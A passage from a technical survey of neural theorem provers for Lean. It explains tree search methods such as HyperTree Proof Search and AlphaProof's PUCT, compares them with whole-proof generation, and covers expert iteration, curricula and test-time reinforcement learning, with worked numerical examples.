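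Suppose that of every ten tactics the model proposes, four are illegal, three are legal but lead to dead ends, and three are right. If the prover discards the illegal ones at once, half of the rest are right, and a ten-step attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries, compared with once in 170,000 without the filter. But if the prover starts from the beginning after each failure, it still needs about 17,000 proposals, instead of the 33 it would need if it could recognize each right tactic immediately. To do better, it needs some way to judge progress. Most tree-search provers use a value estimate, which is a trained network's prediction of how promising a goal state is.

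Provers often take legal steps that achieve nothing. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open prover that took 30 tactics to show that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) for complex x. Most of them just rearranged terms. A program then cut the proof to three tactics by deleting unnecessary steps and rechecking the rest. In one training run, the program shortened 59% of proofs longer than one tactic.

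Running each tactic also gives the model the real goal state before it chooses the next step. A model that writes a whole proof in one go has to predict the state its earlier tactics would have produced.

Checking single steps takes more care than checking a finished file, though. Kripner and Straka used a standard program for running Lean interactively, an old version of which did not pass each tactic's result to the kernel. The program accepted 12 false proofs that their prover found on miniF2F's validation set. They fixed the problem by having the kernel check each new piece of the proof as it appeared. They also check every finished proof separately in ordinary Lean, as Hubert and colleagues do for AlphaProof.

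### Alternatives and subgoals

A tactic often replaces one goal with several. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of proving that n + k ≤ m + k whenever n ≤ m. In Lean, induction on k replaces this goal with two, one for k = 0 and one for the step from k to k + 1. The first is the assumption that n ≤ m. The second follows from the induction hypothesis after a rewriting step.

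A proof search therefore branches in two ways. A goal is an OR node because the prover can choose among several tactics and needs only one that works. A tactic that produces several subgoals is an AND node because the prover has to prove all of them.

Proving subgoals separately can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a tactic produces three subgoals and the model proves each of them once in 100 attempts. If it writes all three proofs together, it succeeds once in 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, attempts. If it works on each subgoal separately and keeps every proof that Lean accepts, it needs 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 attempts on average. The numbers of attempts add instead of multiplying because Lean can check the proof of one subgoal while the others are still open.

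A step-by-step prover gets part of this saving even if it treats the whole list of open goals as one state. After it closes the first of three goals, the state with the other two stays in the tree, and the search can continue from there. But Lean's tactics typically act on the first goal in the list, so, as Kripner and Straka point out, the prover can't start on the last goal until it has closed all the others. If the last goal is unprovable, the prover reaches it only after proving the rest.

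Some subgoals can't be proved separately because they share an unknown. To prove 2 ≤ 5, a prover might use the rule that a ≤ b and b ≤ c imply a ≤ c before choosing a value for b. This leaves two goals in Lean, 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5, where ?m stands for the missing number. Choosing 3 satisfies both goals, but choosing 7 satisfies only the first. Lample and colleagues therefore split goals only when they share no such unknowns, and later provers of this kind do the same.

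### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample and colleagues, most of them at Meta, based their search on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. They list three ways in which theorem proving is harder to search than chess. A prover has unlimited tactics to try, while a chess position has a limited number of legal moves. It also has to prove every subgoal, whereas a chess program can concentrate on its opponent's most likely replies. Finally, a bad tactic can leave an unprovable goal that the search wastes time on, while a weak chess move doesn't necessarily lose the game.

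The search builds a hypergraph in which each node is a goal and each tactic leads from one goal to a set of subgoals, which is empty if the tactic closes the goal. The search repeats a cycle of selection, expansion and backup until it finds a proof or runs out of budget.

In selection, the search starts at the theorem, picks a tactic, and goes down into all of its subgoals at once. It continues until every branch ends in a solved goal or a goal where it hasn't yet tried any tactics. The result is a partial proof, which would be complete if the prover could solve the remaining goals.

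During expansion, a policy network proposes tactics for each of those open goals, and the proof assistant runs them. The search marks a goal as solved if some tactic closes it or leads only to solved subgoals. It marks a goal as invalid, and stops exploring it, if every sampled tactic has failed or led to an invalid subgoal. A goal marked invalid may still be provable, since a tactic the network didn't propose might have worked.

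During backup, the search gives each goal at the end of a branch a value: 1 if it is solved, 0 if it is invalid, and otherwise a critic network's estimate of the probability that the prover can prove it. The value of a goal higher up is the product of the values of its subgoals. Suppose the tactic chosen for the theorem gives subgoals A and B. A splits into a solved goal and one that the critic rates at 0.1, so A gets 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. B leads to a single goal rated 0.5, so B gets 0.5. The theorem gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. For each tactic along the way, the search averages the values from all visits to that tactic and uses the average the next time it selects.

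Multiplying the values assumes that success on one subgoal is independent of success on another. Lample and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity. It is probably too pessimistic, because subgoals of the same theorem tend to need similar knowledge, so a model that can prove one is more likely to prove the next.

The method was a clear advance in 2022. On Metamath, a proof assistant whose only rule is string substitution, a 600-million-parameter model trained on human proofs proved 61.2% of unseen test theorems with 32 searches each. After further training on the results of its own searches, it proved 72.4%. On miniF2F it reached 41.0% with 64 searches, compared with 36.6% for OpenAI's earlier prover GPT-f. It also found a 117-step proof of a formula for tan(3x) in a simple system that Lample and colleagues built for proving identities. Such a proof would be very hard to find by sampling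 whole proofs. Meta AI announced that the method had solved 10 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, five times as many as any earlier AI system.

### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof also searches an AND–OR tree, but it measures progress differently. Its 3-billion-parameter network reads a goal state and produces six candidate tactics and a value. The value estimates minus the number of tactics left to apply, so a goal five steps from its proof should have a value of −5. (The network learns both outputs from proofs that Lean has accepted, which is the subject of the next section.)

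Each round, or simulation, starts at the root and follows one path down to a state that the search hasn't expanded yet. At an ordinary state s, it takes the tactic a with the highest score under a rule called PUCT:

Q(s, a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

N(s, a) is the number of times the search has already taken tactic a from state s. The sum under the square root adds up these counts for all tactics b in the tree at s. The network gives tactic a the probability π(a|s), and the temperature τ reduces the differences between these probabilities. Q(s, a) measures how close the proof seems if the prover uses a:

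Q(s, a) = γ^(−V(s, a) − 1)

Here V(s, a) is the search's current estimate of minus the number of steps left, including a itself, and the discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. If a closes the goal, then V is −1 and Q is 1. The more steps remain, the closer Q gets to 0. The last symbol, c(s), controls how much the search favours tactics it has rarely tried:

c(s) = c_init + log((N(s) + c_base + 1) / c_base)

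N(s) is the number of visits to s, and c_init and c_base are constants. Hubert and colleagues used γ = 0.99, τ = 200, c_init = 0.001 and c_base = 3,200.

Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times and has three tactics to choose from. The probabilities, visits and estimated steps below are invented, and the other columns are calculated from the formulas.

| Tactic | Network's probability | Visits | Estimated steps left | Q | Bonus for few visits | Score |
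|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 70 | 8 | 0.932 | 0.005 | 0.937 |
| B | 0.2 | 29 | 10 | 0.914 | 0.011 | 0.924 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 12 | 0.895 | 0.157 | 1.052 |

The search picks C because it has tried C only once, even though C looks worst on every other measure. If the estimate for C stays at 12 steps, C gets seven visits in a row, and then A has the highest score again. If one of the visits finds a short proof, the estimate improves and the search stays with C.

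The network's probabilities hardly affect this choice. At a temperature of 200, A's probability of 0.5 becomes a weight of 0.997 and C's probability of 0.01 becomes 0.977, so C's weight is only 2% lower even though its probability is one-fiftieth of A's. The network influences the search mainly by determining which tactics enter the tree.

When the search reaches a new state, it samples six tactics and runs them in Lean. It drops those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. It then passes the network's value for the new state back up the path, updating the estimates along the way.

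If none of the six is the right one, further visits to the same six can't help. AlphaProof handles this with progressive sampling, which draws another six tactics at a state whenever

n(s) ≤ C · N(s)^α,

where n(s) is the number of times the network has already sampled tactics there, C is 0.01 and α is 0.6. With these settings, a state gets its second batch after about 2,150 visits and its third after about 6,840. Only states that the search keeps coming back to ever get more ideas. The much smaller NanoProof uses a C of 0.1 and draws its second batch after about 46 visits.

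At an AND node, the prover has to close every subgoal, so the search favors the one that looks hardest by replacing Q with 1 − Q in the PUCT score. If that subgoal turns out to be impossible, the prover has wasted less effort on the easy ones. The preference is fairly mild because a large multiplier on the second term spreads out the visits. With two subgoals at estimated distances of 3 and 20 steps, the harder one would get about two-thirds of the first 100 visits.

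An AND node passes up the minimum value among its subgoals, −20 in this case. A state's value therefore reflects the longest branch of the proof below it, not the total number of steps. Hubert and colleagues chose the minimum over the more natural sum because it encourages the prover to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. Splitting a goal in half shortens the longest branch much more than splitting off one trivial case does. The drawback is that a tactic that creates ten five-step subgoals gets the same value as one that creates a single five-step subgoal, even though it leaves ten times as much work.

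AlphaZero has to make a move at the end of each search, then starts a new search from the resulting position. AlphaProof never has to commit to a tactic, because Lean can restore any earlier state exactly. It keeps one tree for the entire attempt, so a tactic for the first proof step that it initially neglected can still get a large share of the search budget hours later.

### What more search buys

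Hubert and colleagues varied AlphaProof's compute per problem from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a 360-fold range. Over that range, the solve rate rose from 33.2% to 43.7% on the 258 problems of formal-imo, and from 27.9% to 39.4% on a held-out set of 189 PutnamBench problems. Each doubling of compute added a little over one percentage point on average.

The gains on formal-imo were uneven. The solve rate rose from 38.6% to 61.3% in number theory and from 44.8% to 53.1% in algebra, but only from 11.2% to 13.5% in combinatorics. One likely reason is that combinatorics problems often depend on an unusual construction. Search can find new combinations of the tactics the network proposes, but it can't make up for ideas the network almost never proposes.

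A better network can also replace a lot of search. At the end of its main training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of formal-imo with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions of the network solved less of it even with far more simulations.

The returns from more search can also shrink to almost nothing. In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built an open search modelled on AlphaProof's and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter prover, Reaper-1, for it. With 32 searches per problem, Reaper-1 solved 188 of miniF2F's 244 test problems using 512 simulations per search, 194 using 2,048, and 195 using 8,192.

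### Best-first search and the value of a value estimate

Best-first search is a much simpler method that keeps a list of all the states it has reached and always expands the one with the best score. *BFS-Prover* (2025) used it without a value network, scoring each state by the probabilities the policy network assigned to the tactics that led there.

A search can score a partial proof by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, or equivalently by summing their logarithms, but this penalizes long proofs. Ten plausible steps with a probability of 0.3 each have a total log-probability of about −12, while one implausible step with a probability of 0.001 has about −6.9, so the search would expand the one-step path first. BFS-Prover corrects for length. Dividing by the number of steps, for example, raises the ten-step path's score to about −1.2 and leaves the one-step path's at −6.9.

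BFS-Prover also learned from Lean's error messages, by training on pairs of tactics for the same state, one that worked and one that failed. It solved 72.95% of miniF2F. The BFS-Prover paper called this a record at the time and said it challenged the view that provers need complicated tree search. Its successor, BFS-Prover-V2, reached 82.4% with 7 billion parameters and 86.1% with 32 billion.

Removing the learned value estimate lowers accuracy, though the size of the loss varies. When Lample and colleagues replaced their critic's estimates with a constant 0.5, accuracy on the Metamath test set fell from 57.4% to 52.2% with eight searches per theorem. On the system for proving identities, it fell from 78.1% to 65.6%. The constant still favors partial proofs with fewer open goals, because the goals' values are multiplied together, giving 0.125 for three open goals and 0.5 for one.

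When Wang and colleagues set all of Reaper-1's value predictions to zero, it solved 193 problems instead of 195, and its proofs were about one tactic longer on average. But this test used 8,192 simulations, a budget at which more search had stopped helping, and the network had already trained on searches that used the value predictions. A fairer test would also use small budgets, where wasted simulations matter more. The evidence so far suggests that a value estimate helps, but that a good policy network can account for most of the search's success.

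### Tree search or whole proofs?

The published miniF2F scores don't settle which approach is better.

| Prover | Parameters | Method | Budget per problem | miniF2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTree Proof Search | 0.6 billion | AND–OR tree | 64 searches | 41.0% |
| NanoProof | 1 billion | AND–OR tree | 16 searches | 50.8% |
| Reaper-1 | 1.7 billion | AND–OR tree | 32 searches | 79.9% |
| AlphaProof | 3 billion | AND–OR tree | 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% |
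| BFS-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | best-first | total over many runs | 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | whole proofs | 32 attempts | 75.6% |
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 billion | whole proofs | 32 attempts | 86.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | whole proofs | 32 attempts | 84.6% |

The budgets aren't comparable, and AlphaProof and NanoProof used a corrected version of the test. AlphaProof's score shows that tree search can compete with the best whole-proof provers, but its creators had far more compute for training than most other groups. Among the small open provers, whole-proof generation is slightly ahead. On PutnamBench, Reaper-1 proved 21 of 660 problems with tree search, while the 8-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 25 by generating whole proofs.

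The main argument for generating whole proofs is convenience. Any language model can write one, so a whole-proof prover benefits immediately from every improvement in general models, including their ability to plan at length in ordinary language before writing any Lean. Tree search needs specially prepared training data and constant communication with Lean, which uses many CPU cores. Lample and colleagues ran each of their 200 provers on 48 CPU cores.

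Tree search keeps partial progress and can move effort from one subgoal to another during an attempt. It also gets more training signal from each proof, because the distance to the end is known for every state along the way. Best-first search also keeps partial progress and is easier to build, but BFS-Prover treats all open goals as one state, so it can't divide its effort between them.

The line between the two methods is also blurred, because a tactic can be almost any size. AlphaProof's proof of an inequality from the 2020 Olympiad has only two tactics. The first introduces a standard inequality between means, and the second calls one of Lean's automatic procedures with a list of hints. Wang and colleagues found that Reaper-1 moved toward larger tactics during reinforcement learning. On 151 problems that it could solve throughout training, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2,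 while the typical tactic grew from 19 characters to 66 and took more than three times as long to run. Training treats every tactic as one step, however much it does, so the prover learns to pack more into each one and, if this went far enough, would write a whole proof as a single step.

The two approaches also combine well. According to Kripner and Straka, adding the general model Gemini 2.5 Pro as a planner raised BFS-Prover-V2's score from 86.1% to 95.1%. They consider it an open question whether small models with tree search can match large general models at equal compute. (A later section covers general models that call Lean themselves.)

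### A small open version of AlphaProof

Nobody outside Google DeepMind could examine that question with AlphaProof, because its code and data are closed. NanoProof is an attempt to rebuild this kind of prover with public resources. Kripner and Straka first converted 92,927 human proofs from Mathlib into trees of single steps. This was most of the difficulty, because people write Lean proofs to be short and readable and often put several steps on one line. The researchers then trained a 1-billion-parameter network from scratch and improved it for 45 hours on eight graphics processors.

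The final version of NanoProof solved 50.8% of miniF2F with 16 searches of 512 simulations each. Kripner and Straka estimate that this took about 90 times less compute than HyperTree Proof Search, which had scored lower. The estimate is rough, and it doesn't count what it took other people to produce the nearly 97,000 formal problems that NanoProof trained on.

By the same estimate, AlphaProof used about 63,000 times as much compute as NanoProof. That includes translating AlphaProof's training problems into Lean and 500 TPU-days of extra learning on every test problem. The ratio is still about 17,000 if we count only AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning.

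Kripner and Straka also report that, in a typical run, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already reached on the same path, so the prover discarded them. At 32% of states, the network proposed the same tactic more than once. Forcing the network to vary the first token of its proposals raised the score on miniF2F's validation problems by 2 percentage points with a budget of 16 simulations.

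NanoProof shows that a university group can build and run an AlphaProof-style search, but it doesn't show that the search explains AlphaProof's results. Its creators say it isn't strong enough for Olympiad or Putnam problems. It uses nearly the same search algorithm as AlphaProof, so most of the difference in performance must come from the size of the network and how much it has learned.

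## Training on proofs the checker accepts

Every proof that Lean accepts can become a training example. The search that found it may have taken hours, but the finished proof shows which tactic worked in each state. A model trained on it is more likely to choose those tactics in similar states, so its next search can be shorter. Researchers call repeated rounds of search and training expert iteration.

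### Expert iteration as an algorithm

Expert iteration starts with a set of formal statements, which don't need proofs, and a model that can already prove some of them. It then repeats four steps:

1. Attempt every statement with the current model, by writing whole proofs or by tree search.
2. Check the attempts with the proof assistant.
3. Add the accepted proofs to the training data.
4. Train the model on that data and return to step 1.

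The "expert" in the name is the model together with its search, which can prove more than the model can in one attempt. The model learns to imitate this stronger combination, and the next round of search then starts from a better model. The checker has to be exact, because any wrong proof it let through would become training data. (A later section covers training with unreliable verifiers.)

An idealised version shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. Suppose the model writes the proof y for theorem x with probability π(y|x), and let p(x) be its chance of writing a correct proof in one attempt. Among accepted attempts, each correct proof y then appears with probability

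π(y|x) / p(x).

A model that learned this distribution perfectly would prove x on every attempt, whereas the old model needed 1/p(x) attempts on average. But if p(x) is zero, there are no accepted proofs to learn from and the formula is undefined. The model can then improve on x only if what it learns from other theorems carries over.

In this invented example, a model makes 20 attempts per round at each of 300 statements. An attempt succeeds half the time on the 100 easy statements and one time in 50 on the 100 borderline ones. The model can't prove the last 100, because half are true but too hard for it and the other half are false. Training after round 1 raises the success rates as shown in the table.

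| Statements | Success rate in round 1 | Proved in round 1 | Success rate in round 2 | Proved after two rounds | Proved after two rounds without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 0.5 | 100 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 borderline | 0.02 | 33 | 0.1 | 92 | 55 |
| 50 true but too hard | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 9 | 0 |
| 50 false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The borderline statements matter most because the model could already prove the easy ones and learns nothing from those where every attempt fails. The nine proofs in the third row depend entirely on the assumption that practice on borderline statements helps with harder ones. If it doesn't, the loop stalls once the model has proved everything within its reach.

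The accepted proofs are also skewed toward easy statements. Round 1 produces about 1,000 proofs of easy statements and only 40 of borderline ones, so if the model trained on all of them equally, 96% of its examples would be proofs it could already find reliably. Practical systems therefore remove duplicates, limit the number of proofs per statement, or stop attempting statements that have become easy.

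### GPT-f and the first curricula

In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) tried this kind of loop with GPT-f, a language model that proved theorems in Metamath one step at a time. They first trained it on the roughly 38,000 human proofs in Metamath's main library, which contain about 3 million steps. In each of two rounds, they then ran it on the library's training theorems, added the new proofs it found to the data, and retrained it.

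GPT-f also learned to estimate whether it could prove a goal. The labels came from its own searches, which proved some goals and left others open. After two rounds, the largest model tested in this loop, with about 700 million parameters, proved 47.2% of about 1,000 validation theorems, up from 42.6%. When it trained only on the new proofs, without learning this estimate, it reached 43.2%. A smaller model gained about 3.5 points from new proofs alone, but the training theorems already had human proofs, and a second proof of a known theorem may not teach much.

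With a larger search budget, GPT-f proved 56.2% of unseen test theorems, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system. Searching for proofs of the whole training set took about 20,000 GPU-hours per round. Polu and Sutskever found that overfitting did much more damage inside the loop than in ordinary training. They suspected that an overconfident model explored too little and so collected poor data for the next round.

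A program that learns chess by playing itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so the games get harder as it improves. According to OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022), a prover has no comparable automatic way to turn a theorem far beyond its ability into an easier one. OpenAI's researchers instead collected statements of varied difficulty, without proofs, and called the method statement curriculum learning.

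Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, tested training on accepted proofs with a Lean version of GPT-f. They began with about 25,000 theorems from Mathlib and ran one search per theorem in each round. In each round, they retrained the same base model on the human proof steps and all the distinct steps found so far. Over eight rounds, pass@1 on unseen Mathlib theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. On the training theorems, the average proof shortened from 4.8 steps to 4.0, even though the model was proving more of them. By the end, machine-written proofs made up more than 90% of the training data.

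More attempts might have produced the same improvement without any training. To test this, Polu and colleagues ran a second loop that searched repeatedly with a fixed model. They extrapolated its results to estimate what it would have achieved with the compute that expert iteration spent on training. Expert iteration still performed better, and its advantage grew with the number of rounds.

They tested the effect on harder problems with 5,600 computer-generated inequalities, 800 at each of seven levels of difficulty. The model first saw proofs of 100 easy inequalities. At the hardest level, expert iteration eventually proved 6 of the 800, while repeated sampling from the fixed model proved none. Six is a small number, but this is direct evidence that learning from easier theorems can bring harder ones within reach. (Whether that counts as a new ability is part of the dispute about sharpening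 described earlier.)

To prepare the model for competition problems, the researchers wrote 327 textbook and competition exercises in Lean by hand. They added these and the inequalities to the Mathlib theorems, and the model eventually proved 100 of the exercises. The resulting prover solved 36.6% of miniF2F's test problems with 64 attempts each. Before expert iteration it had solved 33.6%, and training on Mathlib theorems alone brought it to 35.2%. That is about 89 problems, compared with 82 and 86, so the extra curriculum added only about three. (OpenAI's announcement gives a score of 41.2%, but this is for the validation problems, with eight attempts each.)

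The complete run took about 2,000 days on one Nvidia A100 processor. Since a single proof search took about 0.1 hours, the same compute could have run roughly 480,000 searches. For a handful of theorems, it could take less compute just to keep searching. Training makes more sense when the model will be used on many theorems, or when no practical amount of search would find the proofs.

### Learning while the search is running

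HyperTree Proof Search, Meta's prover from the previous section, replaced separate rounds with online training. Its search programs sent examples to the training program as soon as they finished a search, and regularly loaded the latest version of the model. A useful proof could improve other searches in the same run.

Lample and colleagues compared online training with a fixed model and with expert iteration, which updated the model less often. More frequent updates led to faster learning and a better final result. On Metamath validation theorems, which the system attempted repeatedly during training, the fixed model levelled off at 66%. The model with online training had passed 74% after seven days and was still improving. On the 160 identities in their simpler system, a larger run reached 91.3%, while a fixed model never exceeded 36% with a similar number of attempts.

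Some of this gain was specific to the theorems the model had practised on. In the main Metamath run, online training raised pass@8 by 20 percentage points on those theorems, which came from the validation set (from 61.0% to 81.0%), and by about 10 points on theorems the model had never attempted (from 55.8% to 65.6%).

Online training also gave good results in Lean, with less GPU time. After one day, or about 230 A100-days, the prover solved 38.9% of miniF2F's test problems, more than OpenAI's 36.6% after 2,000 A100-days. After a week, it solved 40.6%, and it had proved 139 of OpenAI's 327 exercises. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of online training, because the two provers also searched differently, and the GPU count leaves out the many CPU cores that Lample and colleagues used.

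A search often finds several proofs of the same goal, some of them needlessly long. When the model trained on all of them, it solved 40.6% of the identities, compared with 78.1% when it trained on only the shortest proof of each solved goal. A proof that Lean accepts is valid, but it can still be a bad training example. Training on only the shortest proofs helped much less on unseen Metamath theorems, raising the score from 57.2% to 58.8%.

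### AlphaProof's main training

AlphaProof used the same basic loop with far more problems. Its network was pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then fine-tuned on about 300,000 human-written proof steps from Mathlib. Fine-tuning took only about 10 TPU-days and made the network good enough at Lean to start learning from its own proofs.

Hubert and colleagues then needed problems, and people had written far too few in Lean. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, a task known as autoformalization. It produced about 80 million formal statements from about 1 million problems, because it translated each problem in several ways and the researchers ran it again as it improved. Where a problem asked for an answer, such as "find all n", the system inserted a plausible one to make a statement that AlphaProof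 could try to prove. The set also included about 3,500 problems that people had formalized by hand.

Many of the translations were wrong, but a wrong translation is usually still usable for training. Suppose the original problem is to show that n < n² for every whole number n greater than 1, and the translation leaves out the condition "greater than 1". The new statement is false, since 1 is not less than 1², but it is still a clear formal statement. AlphaProof can refute it by substituting n = 1, and the network can learn from the refutation. A later section covers how often translations are wrong and why this matters when someone wants to rely on the result.

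Other mistakes produce statements that are true but different from the original problem. These can be trivial, or more interesting than the original. Training can still use their proofs, because Lean checks each proof against the statement as written. The main drawback is wasted compute, since the network would learn little from a collection full of trivial statements.

A program called the matchmaker chose the problems and randomly assigned each copy of the prover to try to prove or disprove the statement. This wastes many attempts, because every attempt to disprove a true statement fails, but the researchers didn't need to know in advance which of the 80 million statements were true. In the invented example above, the 50 false statements would have provided training data.

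Practice at refuting statements was also useful. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems that asked for an answer, a language model proposed hundreds of candidates. With ten minutes of search per candidate, AlphaProof refuted 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% to another, but only 7% to a third.

The matchmaker gave high priority to statements that AlphaProof had rarely or never attempted, and to those it had solved in only some recent attempts. It gave lower priority to statements that AlphaProof had repeatedly failed to prove or had proved many times in a row, and it never reassigned a statement that AlphaProof had disproved. This concentrated the work on problems that AlphaProof could solve only some of the time. Those problems changed as the network improved, and the matchmaker updated its priorities without anyone having to grade 80 million problems by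 difficulty.

The matchmaker also adjusted how much search each statement received. It began with a base number of simulations and multiplied that number by a fixed factor for each recent failure, up to a maximum. With a factor of two and a base of 500, a statement with three recent failures would get 4,000 simulations. A larger search might find the first proof of a theorem that the network could almost prove, and training on that proof would then reduce the search needed for similar theorems.

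Of its own searches, AlphaProof learned only from those that found a proof or a disproof. The policy learned to predict the tactics in those proofs, and the value estimate learned how many steps remained at each point. One-tenth of each training batch came from human proofs in Mathlib. Earlier provers had also used unproved goals as negative examples, which can be misleading because a goal that one search failed to prove may be easy for the next. AlphaProof avoids those false labels, but its value estimate has no training examples of real dead ends, so the search has to discover them.

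AlphaProof steadily proved or disproved more of its training problems as training progressed, and it also improved on test problems. Hubert and colleagues had removed source material that closely resembled the test problems, which makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the improvement on them. Later versions of the network needed far fewer simulations to reach the same solve rate on past Olympiad problems, which is the clearest sign that training had replaced search. The final version solved 30% with 300 simulations, a rate that early versions could not reach even with far larger searches.

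AlphaProof's reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU-days, and producing the formal problem statements took about 100,000 more. The reinforcement learning alone used as much compute as 160,000 searches of 12 TPU-hours each, or about 620 searches for each of the 258 problems in formal-imo. But training happens only once, and every later search benefits from it. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that training on this scale is probably beyond most academic groups.

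### Making problems at the right level

Translating ordinary mathematics can produce millions of problems, but too few of them may be at the edge of what a particular prover can solve. Polu and colleagues' prover solved 100 of their 327 exercises, which they took as a sign that the gaps between difficulty levels were too large. One solution is to have a model invent new statements.

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025), short for self-play theorem prover, alternates between making conjectures and trying to prove them. This is the closest equivalent to a chess program playing against itself, because the source of problems can change along with the prover. The ideal conjecture is one the prover can prove only occasionally. The system could produce endless variations on 1 + 1 = 2 if it rewarded only provability, or statements that nobody can prove if it rewarded only difficulty.

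Experiments in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) give some indication of how useful the resulting data is. Kim and Yun trained an older prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on 500,000 examples from STP's collection of 3.26 million proofs. Its miniF2F score with 32 attempts rose from 46.2% to 54.9%. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the invented statements, since training on the same number of additional proofs of existing statements might also have improved the prover.

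Hard theorems can also supply easier problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used subgoal decomposition, which splits a theorem into intermediate claims that can serve as separate problems. In the earlier example of three subgoals, each of which the model proves once in 100 attempts, a group of 32 attempts at the whole theorem would almost never contain a correct proof, but 32 attempts at one subgoal would contain one about 28% of the time. Decomposition can therefore replace a problem the model almost never solves with three it sometimes solves, provided that the claims are true, together imply the theorem, and are easier to prove than the theorem itself.

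Lample and colleagues' results support training on subgoals. When their model trained on the shortest proofs of every goal it had solved, not just proofs of the original theorems, its score on the identities rose from 71.3% to 78.1%. On unseen Metamath theorems the gain was smaller, from 57.4% to 58.8%.

### Rewards for individual tactics

Whole-proof provers usually receive one reward for the entire proof. If the first nine tactics are valid and the tenth fails, the proof gets the same zero as one with no valid tactics. Kim and Yun used Lean's error messages to add a reward for each tactic.

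Their system gives every tactic in an accepted proof a reward of 1. In a rejected proof, the tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the tactic with the error and everything after it get −0.1. The later tactics count as errors even if Lean doesn't mark them, because the model wrote them for a state the proof never reached.

These rewards are added to the ordinary ones from GRPO, the training method described earlier, which compares several attempts at the same theorem. Let g be 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one, and let r be the reward for a tactic. Training then adjusts the probability of the tactic's first token in proportion to

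(g − mean of g) / (standard deviation of g) + (r − mean of g),

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group of attempts. The other tokens get only the first term. The table shows the result when one attempt out of four succeeds.

| Position of the tactic | Term for the whole proof | Term for the tactic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the accepted proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
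| In a rejected proof, before the first error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a rejected proof, at or after the first error | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

If all four attempts fail, the first term provides no signal, but the second is still −0.05 for the valid tactics and −0.1 for the rest. The model can therefore learn from a theorem it has never proved, but only to a limited extent, because it could reduce its errors by writing valid tactics that don't advance the proof.

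The gains were small. Kim and Yun trained STP's own prover on 10,000 examples and tested it on miniF2F with 64 attempts per problem. It solved 56.7% before this training, 57.9% after ordinary GRPO, and 59.2% after GRPO with the tactic rewards added. The two methods differ by about three problems. On ProofNet, a set of theorems from undergraduate textbooks, the prover solved 19.1% before this training and 19.0% after either method, also with 64 attempts.

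One of their control experiments also casts doubt on the explanation. When valid and invalid tactics in rejected proofs received the same penalty, the miniF2F score was 58.7% with 64 attempts. With 32 attempts, it was slightly higher than the full method's. With equal penalties, Lean's information about where the proof failed has no effect. The full method was about one point better on ProofNet, so the information may help a little. But much of the improvement could come from putting extra weight on the first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic. Spreading the same reward over all of a tactic's tokens gave only 57.8% on miniF2F.

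### Keeping the proofs for later use

In most of these systems, an accepted proof affects later attempts only by changing the model's parameters. *OProver* also keeps the proofs in a searchable collection, so the prover can look up similar ones while it works. The collection contains about 1.77 million Lean statements and 6.86 million accepted proofs, many of them from other open provers.

Each round of training adds the new proofs to this collection. It also saves examples of repair, in which a failed proof and Lean's error messages lead to a better attempt. The model first learns to imitate these repairs, then trains by reinforcement learning on theorems that it solves in some attempts but not others. AlphaProof's matchmaker also prioritised such borderline problems.

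The 8-billion-parameter version started at 79.5% on miniF2F with 32 attempts. Three rounds of training raised its score to 86.2%, 87.0% and then 91.8%. The 32-billion-parameter version rose from 84.7% to 88.1% and then 93.3% in two rounds. The rounds combined new proofs, practice at repair and reinforcement learning, so these scores can't show how much each contributed.

Retrieving old proofs seems to have accounted for only a small part of the gain. When the larger model had 32 attempts per theorem and could not repair them, removing the retrieved proofs lowered its scores by a further 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points on five test sets. Removing the repairs had already lowered them by 4.3 to 7.4 points.

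## Learning during the attempt: AlphaProof's test-time reinforcement learning

Most provers finish learning before they receive a new theorem. They can search for longer, but the search doesn't change how their network proposes tactics. AlphaProof can keep training while it works on a theorem, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). A language model writes variations of the target theorem, many of them easier, and a copy of AlphaProof practises on them until it can prove the target.

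When a proof needs a tactic that the network almost never proposes, practice can help but more tree search can't. If the tactic has a probability of 0.001, a batch of six proposals from AlphaProof contains it about 0.6% of the time. If practice on a related theorem raises the probability to 0.2, a batch contains it about 74% of the time.

Rute (2024) makes a related argument in *Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem*. Independent searches share no information, and even within one tree, a branch can get stuck on a kind of goal that another branch has already solved. Storing solved goals helps only if the same goal comes up again, but training a network on them can also help with similar goals.

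### Writing the variants

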